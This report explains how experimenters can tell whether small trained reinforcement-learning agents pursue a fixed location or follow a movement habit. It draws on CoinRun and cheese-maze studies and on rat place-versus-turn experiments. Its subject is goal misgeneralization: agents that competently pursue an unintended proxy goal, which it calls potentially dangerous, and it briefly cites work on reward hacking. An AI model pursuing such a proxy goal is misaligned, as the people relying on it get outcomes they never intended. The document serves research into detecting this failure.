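# Behavioral tests for telling a pursued location from a fixed movement habit in small trained policies

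## What is left open when a trained agent goes to the wrong place

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers have trained small agents in simple games and mazes with the reward always in the same place, then moved the reward. Often the agent still goes skilfully to the old place. It may be pursuing a location, meaning that its actions depend on where it stands relative to a particular end position, so its route changes when circumstances do. Or it may be following a movement rule, such as "go right", which does not depend on any end position but happened to finish at the reward on every training level. The two can look identical on video, so telling them apart takes experiments. Psychologists who ran rats through mazes faced much the same problem decades ago.

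### Policies, critics and levels

At each step of training, the agent receives an observation, which in these games is a small colour image of the screen. It picks an action, such as moving left, and receives a reward, which is usually zero. The policy is the function that turns the observation into an action, or into a probability for each available action. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The weights stay fixed after training, including in all the tests, so the agent learns nothing from being tested.

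The training algorithm in most of these studies uses two outputs, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation, and training uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out well. In their online post about these experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out that the critic does not directly choose actions. It can therefore rate one place highly while the actor goes to another, so a high rating for a place is weak evidence that the policy will go there.

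A level is one generated layout, with its walls, objects and start position. A program builds each level from a random seed, so the supply is nearly unlimited. Agents trained on few levels tend to memorize them. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents across a suite of sixteen games needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on old ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so a memorized string of key presses is an unlikely explanation for their agents' behavior. A movement rule is more plausible, because it can work on levels the agent has never seen.

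### CoinRun and the cheese maze

Two games recur in this research. The first is CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed to measure how well agents cope with new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right, with pits, saws and pacing enemies in between. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. In the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, the coin is worth 10 points and always sits next to a wall at the right-hand end.

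The second game, Maze, belongs to the sixteen-game suite, which is called Procgen. A mouse moves up, down, left or right through a maze to find one piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the standard game puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They also trained a series of networks with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around that corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They report some details that matter for testing. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route connects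 any two squares.

The policies in both games have no memory, so each action depends only on the current image. This barely lowers the agents' scores, since Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues designed the standard games to need almost no memory and found that networks with memory scored about the same.

Two features shared by both set-ups cause most of the later problems. First, the start and the reward are always at opposite ends of the level, so moving towards the reward is the same as moving right (or up and to the right) from the first step. Second, the episode ends when the agent reaches the reward. Training therefore includes no steps after arrival, when a policy that pursues that location would act differently from one that keeps moving right.

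### Goal misgeneralization

After training, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in CoinRun. The agent still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only when it happened to be in the way. In the maze with randomly placed cheese, the mouse went to the upper right corner. (This is somewhat too tidy for the network with the larger training region: Mini and colleagues found that it goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the old corner in others.)

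This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent trained on a reward *R* still behaves competently after its surroundings change but earns little, because it now "appears to optimize" some other reward, *R′*. They call *R* the intended objective and *R′* the behavioral objective. Other writers use the term proxy goal for an outcome that coincided with reward in training and that the agent appears to seek when the two no longer coincide.

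A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still behaves capably, which excludes agents that simply break. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional game that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's input image vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner expertly around the course, losing points as it went. Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

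The word "appears" in the definition is important and deliberate. Langosco and colleagues make it precise by statistically comparing goal-directed descriptions of the agent's path with other descriptions. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. They add that this requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it, and that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. Saying that a policy misgeneralized its goal therefore means only that it does something competent and unintended, without establishing what that thing is.

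The formal definition does not distinguish an agent that seeks a place from one that only ever moves in one direction. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues, a reward may depend on the action as well as on the situations before and after it. *R′* could therefore reward standing at the right-hand end of the level, or it could reward every step to the right, so both kinds of agent can fully satisfy the definition.

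### What moving the reward leaves open

The published descriptions show the ambiguity. In their 2021 report, jbkjr and Langosco write that the CoinRun agent learned to "reach the far right end of the level", but they also class the result as an "action space proxy", with "move right" as the example. They put the maze result, in which the mouse went to the top right corner, in the same class. The 2022 paper calls the same maze behaviour a "location proxy" and the CoinRun policy a "directional" one.

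There is some reason to treat the two games differently. In a comment on the 2021 report, the reader adamShimi objected that navigating to the top right corner seems considerably more complex than always moving right. That seems correct, since a mouse that only pressed "up" and "right" would get stuck at the first place where walls blocked both directions, and these mice usually do not. But a movement rule may also include local reactions to walls, and it is hard to judge by intuition how much of the maze behaviour such a rule could reproduce.

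*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) introduces a term that helps explain the standard demonstration. It calls a level non-distinguishing, for a true goal and a proxy goal, when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing for "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", because any policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. Training on such levels does not favor one goal over the other. Moving the cheese away from the corner makes the level distinguishing.

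When an agent heads for the old location after the cheese or coin has been moved, this clearly refutes the explanation that it simply seeks that object. But it does little to show whether the agent is pursuing a location or following a fixed movement habit, because neither explanation depends on where the object is, and that is all the experimenter changed. In the maze, the mouse still starts at the bottom left, and the old corner still lies up and to the right of it. "Go to the corner" and "head up and right, turning where the walls force a turn" can therefore still predict the same moves. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where the character still starts at the left and the level still ends at a wall on the right.

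Langosco and colleagues write that other objectives might also explain what they saw, and that for their purpose it was enough that a plausible proxy exists. For CoinRun, they also tested levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

### Why "it is only a fixed function" settles nothing

One may feel that the question is misguided because a frozen policy is a fixed function from images to actions, so it must have a habit and pursue nothing.

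Every frozen policy is a fixed function, including one that would find the top right corner of a maze from anywhere. For a single maze, such a policy could be a chart with an arrow in each square pointing to the next square on the route to the corner. This chart is a memoryless lookup table, yet a mouse that follows it reaches the corner from every starting square, and still gets there after being moved to another square. A chart with an arrow to the right in every square is also a lookup table, but a mouse that follows it ends up against the first wall in its way. An experimenter can distinguish the two policies by observing how their actions vary with position.

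Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that one can describe the same system as a device, by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimizes. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple: "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting". For the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the agent description is much simpler. The network can play well without searching through future moves, so it is entirely reactive. Yet its description as a device is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, while its description as an agent is that it optimizes for winning at Go.

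It is just as easy to make the opposite error and accept any goal at all, in which case every policy has one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that a measure of goal-directedness must somehow rule out the trivial result that each policy maximizes an idiosyncratic utility function fitted to its own behaviour. A network's full set of weights would also trivially capture what it does, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, look for a handful of variables that predict it. They used mazes containing two objects that the agent had never met together in training, and gave each object a single score per agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would more often reach first in about 90% of held-out pairs. This shows that a short description of a small maze policy can predict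 choices it was not trained to make, though the result concerns preferences between objects and may not extend to places.

Experiments can test which compact description, written down in advance, better predicts the policy's actions in situations outside its training. One description might be that the policy pursues the top right corner, and another that it heads up and right and reacts to walls in a specified way. Neither description is a claim about what the network wants or represents internally.

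The tests have to use new situations. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through the possible continuations of the game and one that looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player still plays perfectly, but the table player now loses to almost anybody. You could not have found this difference by watching more games under the old rules, just as you cannot find out whether an agent pursues the end of the level by running it on more ordinary CoinRun levels.

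### What each answer predicts

Suppose someone tries to keep a trained agent away from the old location by building a wall across its usual route, leaving a way round that begins with several steps to the left. If the agent follows the rule "go right", the wall works, because the agent pushes against it until time runs out. If the agent pursues the location and is competent enough, the wall only delays it. Or suppose the level now continues for some distance past the old location. An agent with the movement rule keeps going and ends up somewhere nobody had in mind, while one that pursues the location should stop there, or come back after overshooting.

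Whether the agent is pursuing a location or following a fixed movement habit affects how worrying its failure is. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, since an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Their argument is stronger for an agent that gets around obstacles than for one that a well-placed wall would stop, although an agent that moves competently in one direction can still do enough damage along the way to matter.

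Because the test depends on the agent being competent enough to take a detour, success is stronger evidence than failure. If an agent backs away from a new wall, goes around it and reaches the old location, the rule "go right" cannot explain its behavior. An agent that stays stuck at the wall may be following a movement rule, or it may be pursuing the location but be bad at detours because it rarely needed them in training.

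## Writing down the rival explanations before testing

A test can separate two explanations only where they predict different behaviour, so the first step is to write each one down precisely enough that someone else could work out what the agent will do in any given square. "It is after the corner" and "it goes up and to the right" are both too vague, because the first doesn't specify what the agent does if the corner moves and the second doesn't specify what it does at a wall. A good way to check an explanation is to try writing it as a short program that could run on the level in place of the policy.

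### Six candidates

The crudest rival explanation is that the agent replays the sequence of moves that worked in training, whatever it observes. A memoryless policy cannot do exactly this, because it has no record of which step it is on. The closest it can come is learning the right action for each square on the usual route and nothing useful elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues include this case in their list of ways a policy trained on one maze, with a fixed start and a fixed goal, might generalize. The policy might go reliably to the old goal position, memorize the one path and act randomly off it, or reach the goal wherever it is. Their list omits a movement rule that also works off the usual path.

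The next explanation is a fixed direction, where the agent presses "right" at every step without using the observation. This is easy to confuse with the goal of reaching the rightmost position. Langosco and colleagues write that their CoinRun policy goes "as far right as possible", which sounds like a direction but, taken literally, ranks positions and favours the rightmost one the agent can reach. The two differ in behaviour only where something blocks the way to the right and the agent must first step up, down or left to get any further. An agent with the goal takes those steps, unlike one that always presses "right". Making the level longer would not help tell them apart, since both would carry on to the new end.

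A fixed habit can also be described as pursuing a goal, because every policy is optimal under some reward function, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves. For the rule "press right", one such function gives one point per press. One point per square moved to the right would not work, since an agent at the right-hand wall could earn more by stepping left and right forever. The usual remedy is to admit only simple goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) treats a reward function as simple if it is sparse, and in one setting rewards only 1% of the possible transitions. On a 7 by 7 grid with four actions, a reward for stepping into one corner applies to two of the 196 combinations of square and action, while a reward for pressing "right" applies to 49. By that standard, reaching the corner is a much better candidate for a goal, and pressing "right"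 is better described as a rule.

A more serious candidate combines a direction with a reaction to obstacles, using only the squares around the agent, for example "right if the next square is free, otherwise up". There is some evidence that training produces shortcuts of roughly this kind. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents on a grid with seven columns and two rows, where the observation gave the column in seven binary digits and the row in an eighth. The best route stayed in the top row, so the agent could ignore the eighth digit. They then tested the agents with a diversion that forced them into the bottom row. Agents trained with PPO, the algorithm that Langosco and colleagues also used, at first got better at this test, then got worse as they settled on one route. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of older experience, solved the task both with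 and without the diversion.

Suau and colleagues call such shortcuts habits. In their usage, any policy that ignores something it never needed on its usual path has a habit, so the term covers more than movement rules. Their agents trained on a single small grid, whereas the CoinRun and maze agents took far more varied routes. The experiment therefore suggests only that the CoinRun and maze agents could have learned a movement rule.

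Another possible explanation is that the agent approaches a visible landmark, such as a wall or a corner. If the landmark moves, the agent follows it. Langosco and colleagues mention this possibility for CoinRun, where the agent might head for a tall wall that faces left. I use "approach" strictly to mean that the agent only makes moves that reduce its straight-line distance to the landmark.

An agent might instead head for fixed coordinates, but this explanation is incomplete without saying where the coordinates are measured from. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout explains that the cheese-maze game surrounds small mazes with extra wall, so that a 3 by 3 maze has 11 squares of wall on each side. The maze's upper right corner therefore appears at a different point in the image for each maze size. A policy that headed for one fixed point in the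 image would have failed on many training mazes, unless that point was at the extreme upper right, because the nearest square it could reach would then always be the maze's own upper right corner.

The size of the target region also matters. MacDermott and colleagues widened the rewarded region of a small grid from one square to as many as four along the top row and back column. The best policy went to the nearest rewarded squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone. "The top right square" and "anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares" are likewise different candidate targets, since an agent with the broader target could stop as soon as it entered the region.

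The last candidate is route planning, in which the agent takes the shortest open route to an end position, even if the first steps lead away from it. This is the easiest candidate to write as a program. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves with those of A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with layouts ranging from no inner walls to a full maze. The goal in those grids is known, whereas a test for a pursued location would give A* the old location as its goal.

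It is plausible that a small network could plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a network of 1.29 million weights solves more levels of a box-pushing puzzle when forced to wait a few steps before its first move. That network has a memory, which lets it use the extra time. The maze network of Mini and colleagues has 3.5 million weights but no memory, so it would have to work out each move in a single pass through its layers. The planning explanation requires only that the policy act as a planner would, regardless of how it computes its moves.

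### Distinguishing levels

The next step is to find levels on which the candidates disagree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal version of this idea for two goals, a true goal *R* and a proxy goal *R′*. For a level *θ*, let Best(*R*, *θ*) be the set of policies that earn the highest expected return under *R*, where return is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. The non-distinguishing levels met earlier are those where

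Best(*R′*, *θ*) ⊆ Best(*R*, *θ*).

Their second definition adds a tolerance *C*. Let Best_C(*R*, *θ*) be the policies whose return under *R* falls short of the highest by at most *C*. The level is possibly *C*-distinguishing if

Best(*R′*, *θ*) ⊄ Best_C(*R*, *θ*),

which means that at least one policy that is perfect for the proxy loses more than *C* under the true goal. With *C* = 0 every level falls into one class or the other. With a larger *C* some levels fall into neither, because perfect proxy policies lose something on them but never more than *C*.

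The two goals play different roles in these definitions. Suppose the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, and the episode continues after the mouse reaches the cheese. Every policy that takes the shortest way to the corner also takes the shortest way to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. Swapping the goals makes it distinguishing, because a policy can collect the cheese and stay there without going to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept this asymmetry because they want to know whether training on a level discourages the proxy, and have no interest in discouraging the true goal.

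The word "possibly" is there because a proxy may allow several perfect policies. In an open grid with the mouse at the bottom left and the cheese at the bottom right, only one of the shortest routes to the top right corner passes the cheese. If a corner-seeking mouse happens to take that route, it collects the cheese, and the experimenter can't tell whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner.

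The definition needs changing to test a pursued location against a movement rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study shortcut reward functions, which they contrast with the shortcut policies that Suau and colleagues study, and a movement rule is a shortcut policy. The following adaptation is new to this report. Each hypothesis specifies which actions it allows in each square of a level. A level and starting square distinguish two hypotheses if no complete run of the agent fits both. If some runs fit both and others fit only one, the level is possibly distinguishing.

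This version treats the hypotheses alike, since neither is the goal the designer wanted. It also includes the starting square, because a layout can separate two hypotheses from one start but not from another. Real policies choose actions probabilistically and sometimes make mistakes, so "consistent" has to allow for some errors.

### An example on a 7 by 7 grid

An open grid has squares numbered (column, row), from (1,1) at the bottom left to (7,7) at the top right. An agent trained to go from (1,1) to a reward at (7,7) always ends up there. One hypothesis is that it follows the rule "right if free, otherwise up". The other is that it pursues (7,7).

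From any square, the rule takes the agent right to column 7 and then up to row 7. It therefore reaches (7,7) from all 49 squares, always by a shortest route. A location-seeker that goes right first whenever it has a choice makes exactly the same move in every square on the way. Trying every possible start in this grid would not separate them. (A location-seeker that sometimes goes up first would give itself away, but one cannot count on that.)

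Even a fixed sequence does well here. Six moves right and then six up lead from (1,1) to (7,7), and they also lead there from any other square because the outer walls block the extra moves.

Adding two columns on the right and two rows at the top makes a 9 by 9 grid. From (1,1), the rule takes the agent along the bottom row to (9,1) and then up to (9,9), where an agent that seeks the top right corner also ends. An agent that seeks the coordinates (7,7) turns upward at column 7 and stops at its target. The larger grid distinguishes the rule from the coordinates, but not from the corner. The fixed sequence also ends at (7,7) when it starts from (1,1), so a run that stops there does not prove that the agent pursues those coordinates. Starting from (3,1) separates these two explanations, because the sequence then ends at (9,7) and an agent that seeks (7,7) still ends at (7,7).

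If the agent starts at (4,4) on the 7 by 7 grid, with walls on (5,4) and (4,5), an agent following the rule can't move right, so it tries to move up and pushes against the wall forever. A planner steps left to (3,4) or down to (4,3) and reaches (7,7) in 8 moves, two more than it would need without the walls.

The result of this test depends on where the agent starts. With the same two walls, the rule still reaches (7,7) from 43 of the 47 free squares, failing only from the four squares of row 4 to the left of the wall. An experimenter who started the agent at (1,1) would see it run along the bottom row, far from the walls, and might report that it had coped with them.

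A successful detour refutes only the rules you have written down. If the rule is changed to "right if free, otherwise up, otherwise down", the agent steps down from (4,4), moves right to column 7 and climbs to (7,7), in 8 moves, just like the planner. But if the run continues after arrival, the new rule makes the agent bounce between (7,7) and (7,6), while a planner stays put. And with a third wall on (4,3), the new rule leaves the agent stuck at (4,4), while a planner leaves by the left and still needs only 8 moves. Better obstacle-following rules can pass harder detours than this one.

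### The predictions in a table

The table applies all six candidates to five tests. In each case, training took place in the open 7 by 7 grid with the start at (1,1) and the reward at (7,7). The tests are as follows:

- New start: the same grid, starting at (3,2).
- Displacement: the agent starts at (1,1), and after six moves the experimenter puts it on (2,3).
- Detour: walls on (5,4) and (4,5), starting at (4,4).
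- New layout: the open 9 by 9 grid, starting at (1,1).
- Moved target: the 7 by 7 grid with the reward object at (2,2), starting at (4,4).

Each entry gives the square where the agent ends up.

| Hypothesis | New start | Displacement | Detour | New layout | Moved target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence: six right, six up | (7,7) | (2,7) | stuck at (4,4) | (7,7) | (7,7) |
| Fixed direction: right | (7,2) | (7,3) | stuck at (4,4) | (9,1) | (7,4) |
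| Right if free, otherwise up | (7,7) | (7,7) | stuck at (4,4) | (9,9) | (7,7) |
| Direct approach to the top right corner | (7,7) | (7,7) | stuck at (4,4) | (9,9) | (7,7) |
| Direct approach to coordinates (7,7) | (7,7) | (7,7) | stuck at (4,4) | (7,7) | (7,7) |
| Route planning | (7,7) | (7,7) | (7,7) in 8 moves | (7,7) if it plans to coordinates, (9,9) if to the corner | (7,7) |

Moving the target would identify an agent that pursues the reward object, because it would end at (2,2), while the other five candidates all predict (7,7). Only the detour distinguishes the planner from the rest, and getting stuck there is equally consistent with a direct approach and a movement rule.

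The rule "right if free, otherwise up" and the direct approach to the corner agree in every column of the table, so the five tests together could not distinguish them. They agree because the top right corner of a rectangle lies up and to the right of every other square. Distinguishing them would require a landmark that the experimenter can move to the other side of the agent. For instance, if a coloured tile had marked the corner during training, the experimenter could move the tile to (1,7) and see whether the agent turned left.

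The tests also differ in how much they change besides what is being tested. *Breaking Habits* (2025) separates generalizing to other trajectories within the same environment from generalizing to environments with different rewards, observations or dynamics. A new start or a displacement puts the agent on an unfamiliar path through a familiar level. A new layout also changes what the agent sees, so if it wanders aimlessly there, the unfamiliar observations may be the cause. It makes sense to run the tests within the familiar level first.

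### Fixing the predictions in advance

After watching the runs, one can make almost any hypothesis fit them by changing it. If the agent gets round the two walls, a supporter of the movement rule can add "otherwise down" to the rule. If the agent gets stuck, a supporter of the pursued location can say that the agent is bad at detours. Either change may be right, but the result doesn't count as evidence for the changed hypothesis, which has to predict something new. Writing the predictions down beforehand makes it obvious when someone has changed a hypothesis to fit the result.

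The maze-network study is a rare example. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout online), who led the project, wrote that team members each recorded predictions throughout to guard against hindsight bias. After the first phase of experiments, but before the team published its results on 11 March 2023, he invited outsiders to do the same. He told them how the network had been trained, then asked how it would behave when the cheese was outside the usual region and which features of a maze would matter. He also promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

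Some questions were usefully exact. Forecasters had to give one probability that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese the closer it was in a straight line, and another that it would be more likely the closer the cheese was in steps along the corridors. Another question covered a possible artifact, identified in advance. Because the policy picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, a longer path gives it more chances to take a wrong step, and that alone could make it seem less attracted to distant cheese.

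One forecaster expected the mouse to go to the top right unless it came near the cheese, perhaps with a sharp cut-off at about five squares. The forecaster also thought that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and that the number of steps through the maze would not. In a follow-up analysis, Peli Grietzer, a co-author of the study, found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth, with no threshold, and that the evidence was strong for distance in steps and weak for straight-line distance. We can tell that the forecast was wrong on both counts only because it was specific and came before the analysis. It was not fully independent of the results, however, since the forecaster admitted to having already talked to the team about them.

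However, the exercise could not have shown whether the mouse was pursuing a location or following a movement rule, because its questions about behaviour concerned when the mouse would choose the cheese. The same forecaster wrote that the mouse would "still go to the top right" and, a few words later, that the simplest algorithm was to "go to the right in general", which is a different hypothesis. The forecaster did suggest a more probing experiment, using a maze with two long branches that both end in the top right and moving the cheese from one to the other.

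The questions also defined the key squares as places where the mouse must choose between the cheese and the top right. Mini and colleagues report that in certain mazes the policy goes to neither. The team had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. A list of predictions should therefore include "none of these" and a rule for when it applies. Brown and Young did this in their two-object mazes by recording which object the agent reached first and counting it as a separate outcome if the agent reached neither within 200 steps.

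A time limit also defines "stuck" before the test begins. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* stops each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route, to catch agents that move back and forth between the same squares. In the two-wall detour, that would allow 12 moves. A longer limit may be fairer to a small policy that rarely had to turn back in training, provided the experimenter chooses it before watching the agent.

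## New starting points: how animal experiments separated place, turn and direction

The mildest test changes only where the agent starts in the level. If the agent learned one route, its moves from a start off that route may show whether it was following the route or heading for the end of it. Psychologists developed this test on rats from the 1940s onwards, and found that its best-known version can't separate two of the explanations that matter most here.

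### The cross-maze probe

The maze is shaped like a plus sign, with arms pointing north, south, east and west. During training, the experimenter always starts the rat at the end of the south arm and puts food at the end of the west arm. A barrier closes the north arm, so the rat runs north to the junction and can only turn left or right. It must turn left to reach the food, and after a few dozen trials it does so nearly every time.

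A rat that has learned to turn left and a rat that has learned where the food is behave identically during training, so the experimenter then gives the rat a single test run, called a probe trial. The experimenter closes the south arm, opens the north arm and starts the rat there, with no food in either side arm. The rat now runs south, so the west arm is on its right. If it learned to turn left, it turns left again and ends up in the east arm, but if it learned where the food was, it turns right and goes to the west arm.

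A rat may learn from finding an arm empty, so experimenters can run only a few probes on each animal. A frozen policy doesn't learn from the tests, so an experimenter can test it from every starting square and repeat each test to average out the randomness in its choices.

### Tolman, Hull and the question of what rats learn

The probe grew out of a dispute between two American psychologists. Clark Hull held that learning links a stimulus to a response, so that the sight of the junction comes to trigger a turn, and that each reward strengthens the link. Edward Tolman held that a rat learns the layout of its surroundings and uses this knowledge, which he later called a cognitive map, to work out how to reach the food. He pointed to rats that took shortcuts they had never used before. According to the review *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), Hull's followers expected rats to learn a turn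 faster than a place, and Tolman's followers expected the reverse.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested this in 1946. They listed three things a rat might have learned: to run along paths with certain features, such as a pattern of knotholes; to turn right at the junction; or to head for the place where the food is, such as under the window. Earlier work suggested that rats make poor use of cues inside a maze, so the experimenters compared only the last two.

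Tolman and colleagues gave two groups of rats different tasks. Every rat started from one arm on some trials and from the opposite arm on others. For the place group, the food stayed in the same arm, so the correct turn depended on the start. For the turn group, the food changed arms so that the same turn was always correct. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that all the rats in the place group managed ten correct runs in a row, while only three of the eight in the turn group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and colleagues concluded that heading for the goal was "simpler and more primitive" than turning right.

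Two years later, Blodgett and McCutchan got the opposite result. Their rats always had the same start and the same food location, so either solution worked. The surroundings were plain except for one landmark, a reflective disc ten inches across just outside the maze. After training, the experimenters moved the disc to the other side of the room. Rats that used it to find the food should then have chosen the opposite arm, but most made the same turn as before. However, *Place vs. Response Learning* points out that a rat that did follow the disc might simply have learned to run towards it, which requires no knowledge of where the food is. Later experimenters therefore filled the room with many different objects, kept them in place and moved the rat's starting point instead.

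Dozens of such experiments followed, with mixed results. In 1957 Frank Restle reviewed them and concluded that "nothing in the nature of a rat" made it a place learner or a turn learner. A rat uses whatever cues are relevant, and how much each kind of cue matters depends on how many the surroundings supply and which ones the animal can sense. Rats tended to learn places in rooms full of distinct objects and turns in bare or uniform rooms. Restle thought that further attempts to settle the general question would be "fruitless".

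Something similar probably holds for trained policies. There may be no general answer to whether reinforcement-learning agents learn places or movement rules, since much will depend on what their training images made easy to use. It is better to ask whether a particular policy pursues a particular location.

### One rat can learn both solutions

Packard and McGaugh ran the most influential version of the cross-maze probe in 1996. Their rats had 28 training trials over a week before a probe on day 8, then another 28 trials before a second probe on day 16. On day 8, significantly more of the untreated rats went to the place where the food had been. On day 16, most made the turn they had made in training. Both solutions worked equally well throughout training, so the rats' success rate would not have revealed the change.

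Just before each probe, Packard and McGaugh injected some of the rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly silences nearby brain tissue. They injected it into either the hippocampus, which is involved in memory for places, or the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place, and silencing the caudate nucleus made no difference. On day 16, silencing the hippocampus made no difference, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place again.

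This last result is important because an anaesthetic can't teach a rat where the food is. These rats must still have known the place on day 16, when the untreated rats were making turns. Both solutions were present, and the probe showed only which one the rats were using that day. In 1999 Packard showed that he could influence which solution rats used by injecting glutamate, a chemical that excites nerve cells, after some of the early training sessions. Rats that received it in the hippocampus mostly went to the place on both probes, and rats that received it in the caudate nucleus mostly made the turn on both.

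Other experiments also show that place and turn learning can coexist. Gibson and Shettleworth (2005), in *Place versus response learning revisited*, trained rats on a maze where place and turn both led to food, then rearranged it to test each separately. Well-trained rats did well on both tests.

The timing of the change is less consistent. Chang and Gold (2003) probed six rats after every 20 trials, up to 100, and found an even earlier switch. Five of the six went to the place on the first probe, but most made the turn from the second probe onwards. In water-filled mazes, however, rats often show no early preference, or start with turns and switch to places later. *Place vs. Response Learning* suggests that the stress of swimming may be partly responsible, since stress favours turns in other experiments too.

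Experimenters should therefore report which copy of a trained policy they tested. Training programs usually save copies at intervals, and two copies with almost the same score could behave differently from a new start. Results from the PPO agents in Suau and colleagues' diversion test suggest this. The same copy may also follow a movement rule from one start and pursue a location from another, so experimenters should report the starts too.

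### Place and compass direction agree on the usual probe

The cross-maze probe can show that a rat is not repeating a turn, but it can't show that the rat is going to a place. The food was in the west arm, so a rat that had learned to go west at the junction, taking its bearings from objects around the room, would choose the same arm as a rat that had learned the food's location.

Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews made this objection in 1949. It applied to Tolman's experiment too, because the place group had started from opposite sides of the maze but always left the junction in the same compass direction.

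They solved this by moving the maze. If a T-shaped maze has its stem to the south and food at the end of its east arm, sliding the whole maze east can put the end of the west arm exactly where the food used to be. A rat that goes to the old place must then turn left into the west arm, whereas a rat that always goes east or always turns right will enter the east arm.

Blodgett and colleagues slid and rotated the maze between trials so that only one solution worked for each group. According to *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* (Hamilton, Akers and colleagues, 2008), rats made the most errors when only a constant place led to food, and the fewest when a constant turn or a constant direction did. Tolman's "place" rats may well have learned a direction, then.

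In 2003 Skinner and colleagues repeated the comparison in a T-maze and in an open field. They required 18 correct trials out of 20, and most of the place rats never met that criterion. But they suspected that these rats had not noticed that the maze had moved, because the view from its two positions was so similar. When they rotated the maze between trials instead of sliding it, rats learned the place task as quickly as the others.

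Whyte found the same pattern in a water-filled T-maze. Only one of eight rats learned the place task within 136 trials when the maze slid sideways, while all eight learned it when the maze rotated. Whyte also discusses how rats could succeed in the rotated maze without learning a place. A rat with two distinct starts could learn a separate rule for each, such as "if heading north, turn right", and reach the same place from both without knowing that they led there.

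The same explanation could apply to any policy trained from a few fixed starts. The policy may perform well from all of them because it learned several separate habits, so the test needs starts that were not used in training.

### Four probes that together separate three explanations

A T-junction offers only two choices, so a single probe can't separate all three explanations: place, turn and direction. Whyte therefore divided 33 rats among four kinds of probe, each of which groups the explanations differently. All the rats had learned to swim to a hidden platform from one fixed start, always making the same turn. Each rat took its probe twice, after 16 training trials and again after 64. The table shows which arm the rats entered first.

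| Change on the probe | Rats | Choices it offers | After 16 trials | After 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze slid sideways | 8 | Place, or turn and direction | 4 place, 4 turn and direction | 8 turn and direction |
| Maze moved and rotated by 90° | 9 | Place, or turn | 1 place, 8 turn | 9 turn |
| Start on the opposite side (the cross-maze probe) | 8 | Turn, or place and direction | 6 turn, 2 place and direction | 1 turn, 7 place and direction |
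| Start on the opposite side, maze slid sideways | 8 | Direction, or place and turn | 2 direction, 6 place and turn | 4 direction, 4 place and turn |

The cross-maze probe alone would have indicated seven place learners out of eight after 64 trials. The top two rows make that very hard to believe, because no rat in them chose the place over the other solutions. Whyte therefore attributes the seven choices to direction. This is a good inference, although it assumes that different rats learned the same thing.

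The result in the bottom row is less clear. After 64 trials, the rats' first choices were evenly split, but they spent significantly more of the 60-second test in the arm that matched the trained direction. The two measures also gave different results on other probes, so experimenters should state in their written predictions which one counts.

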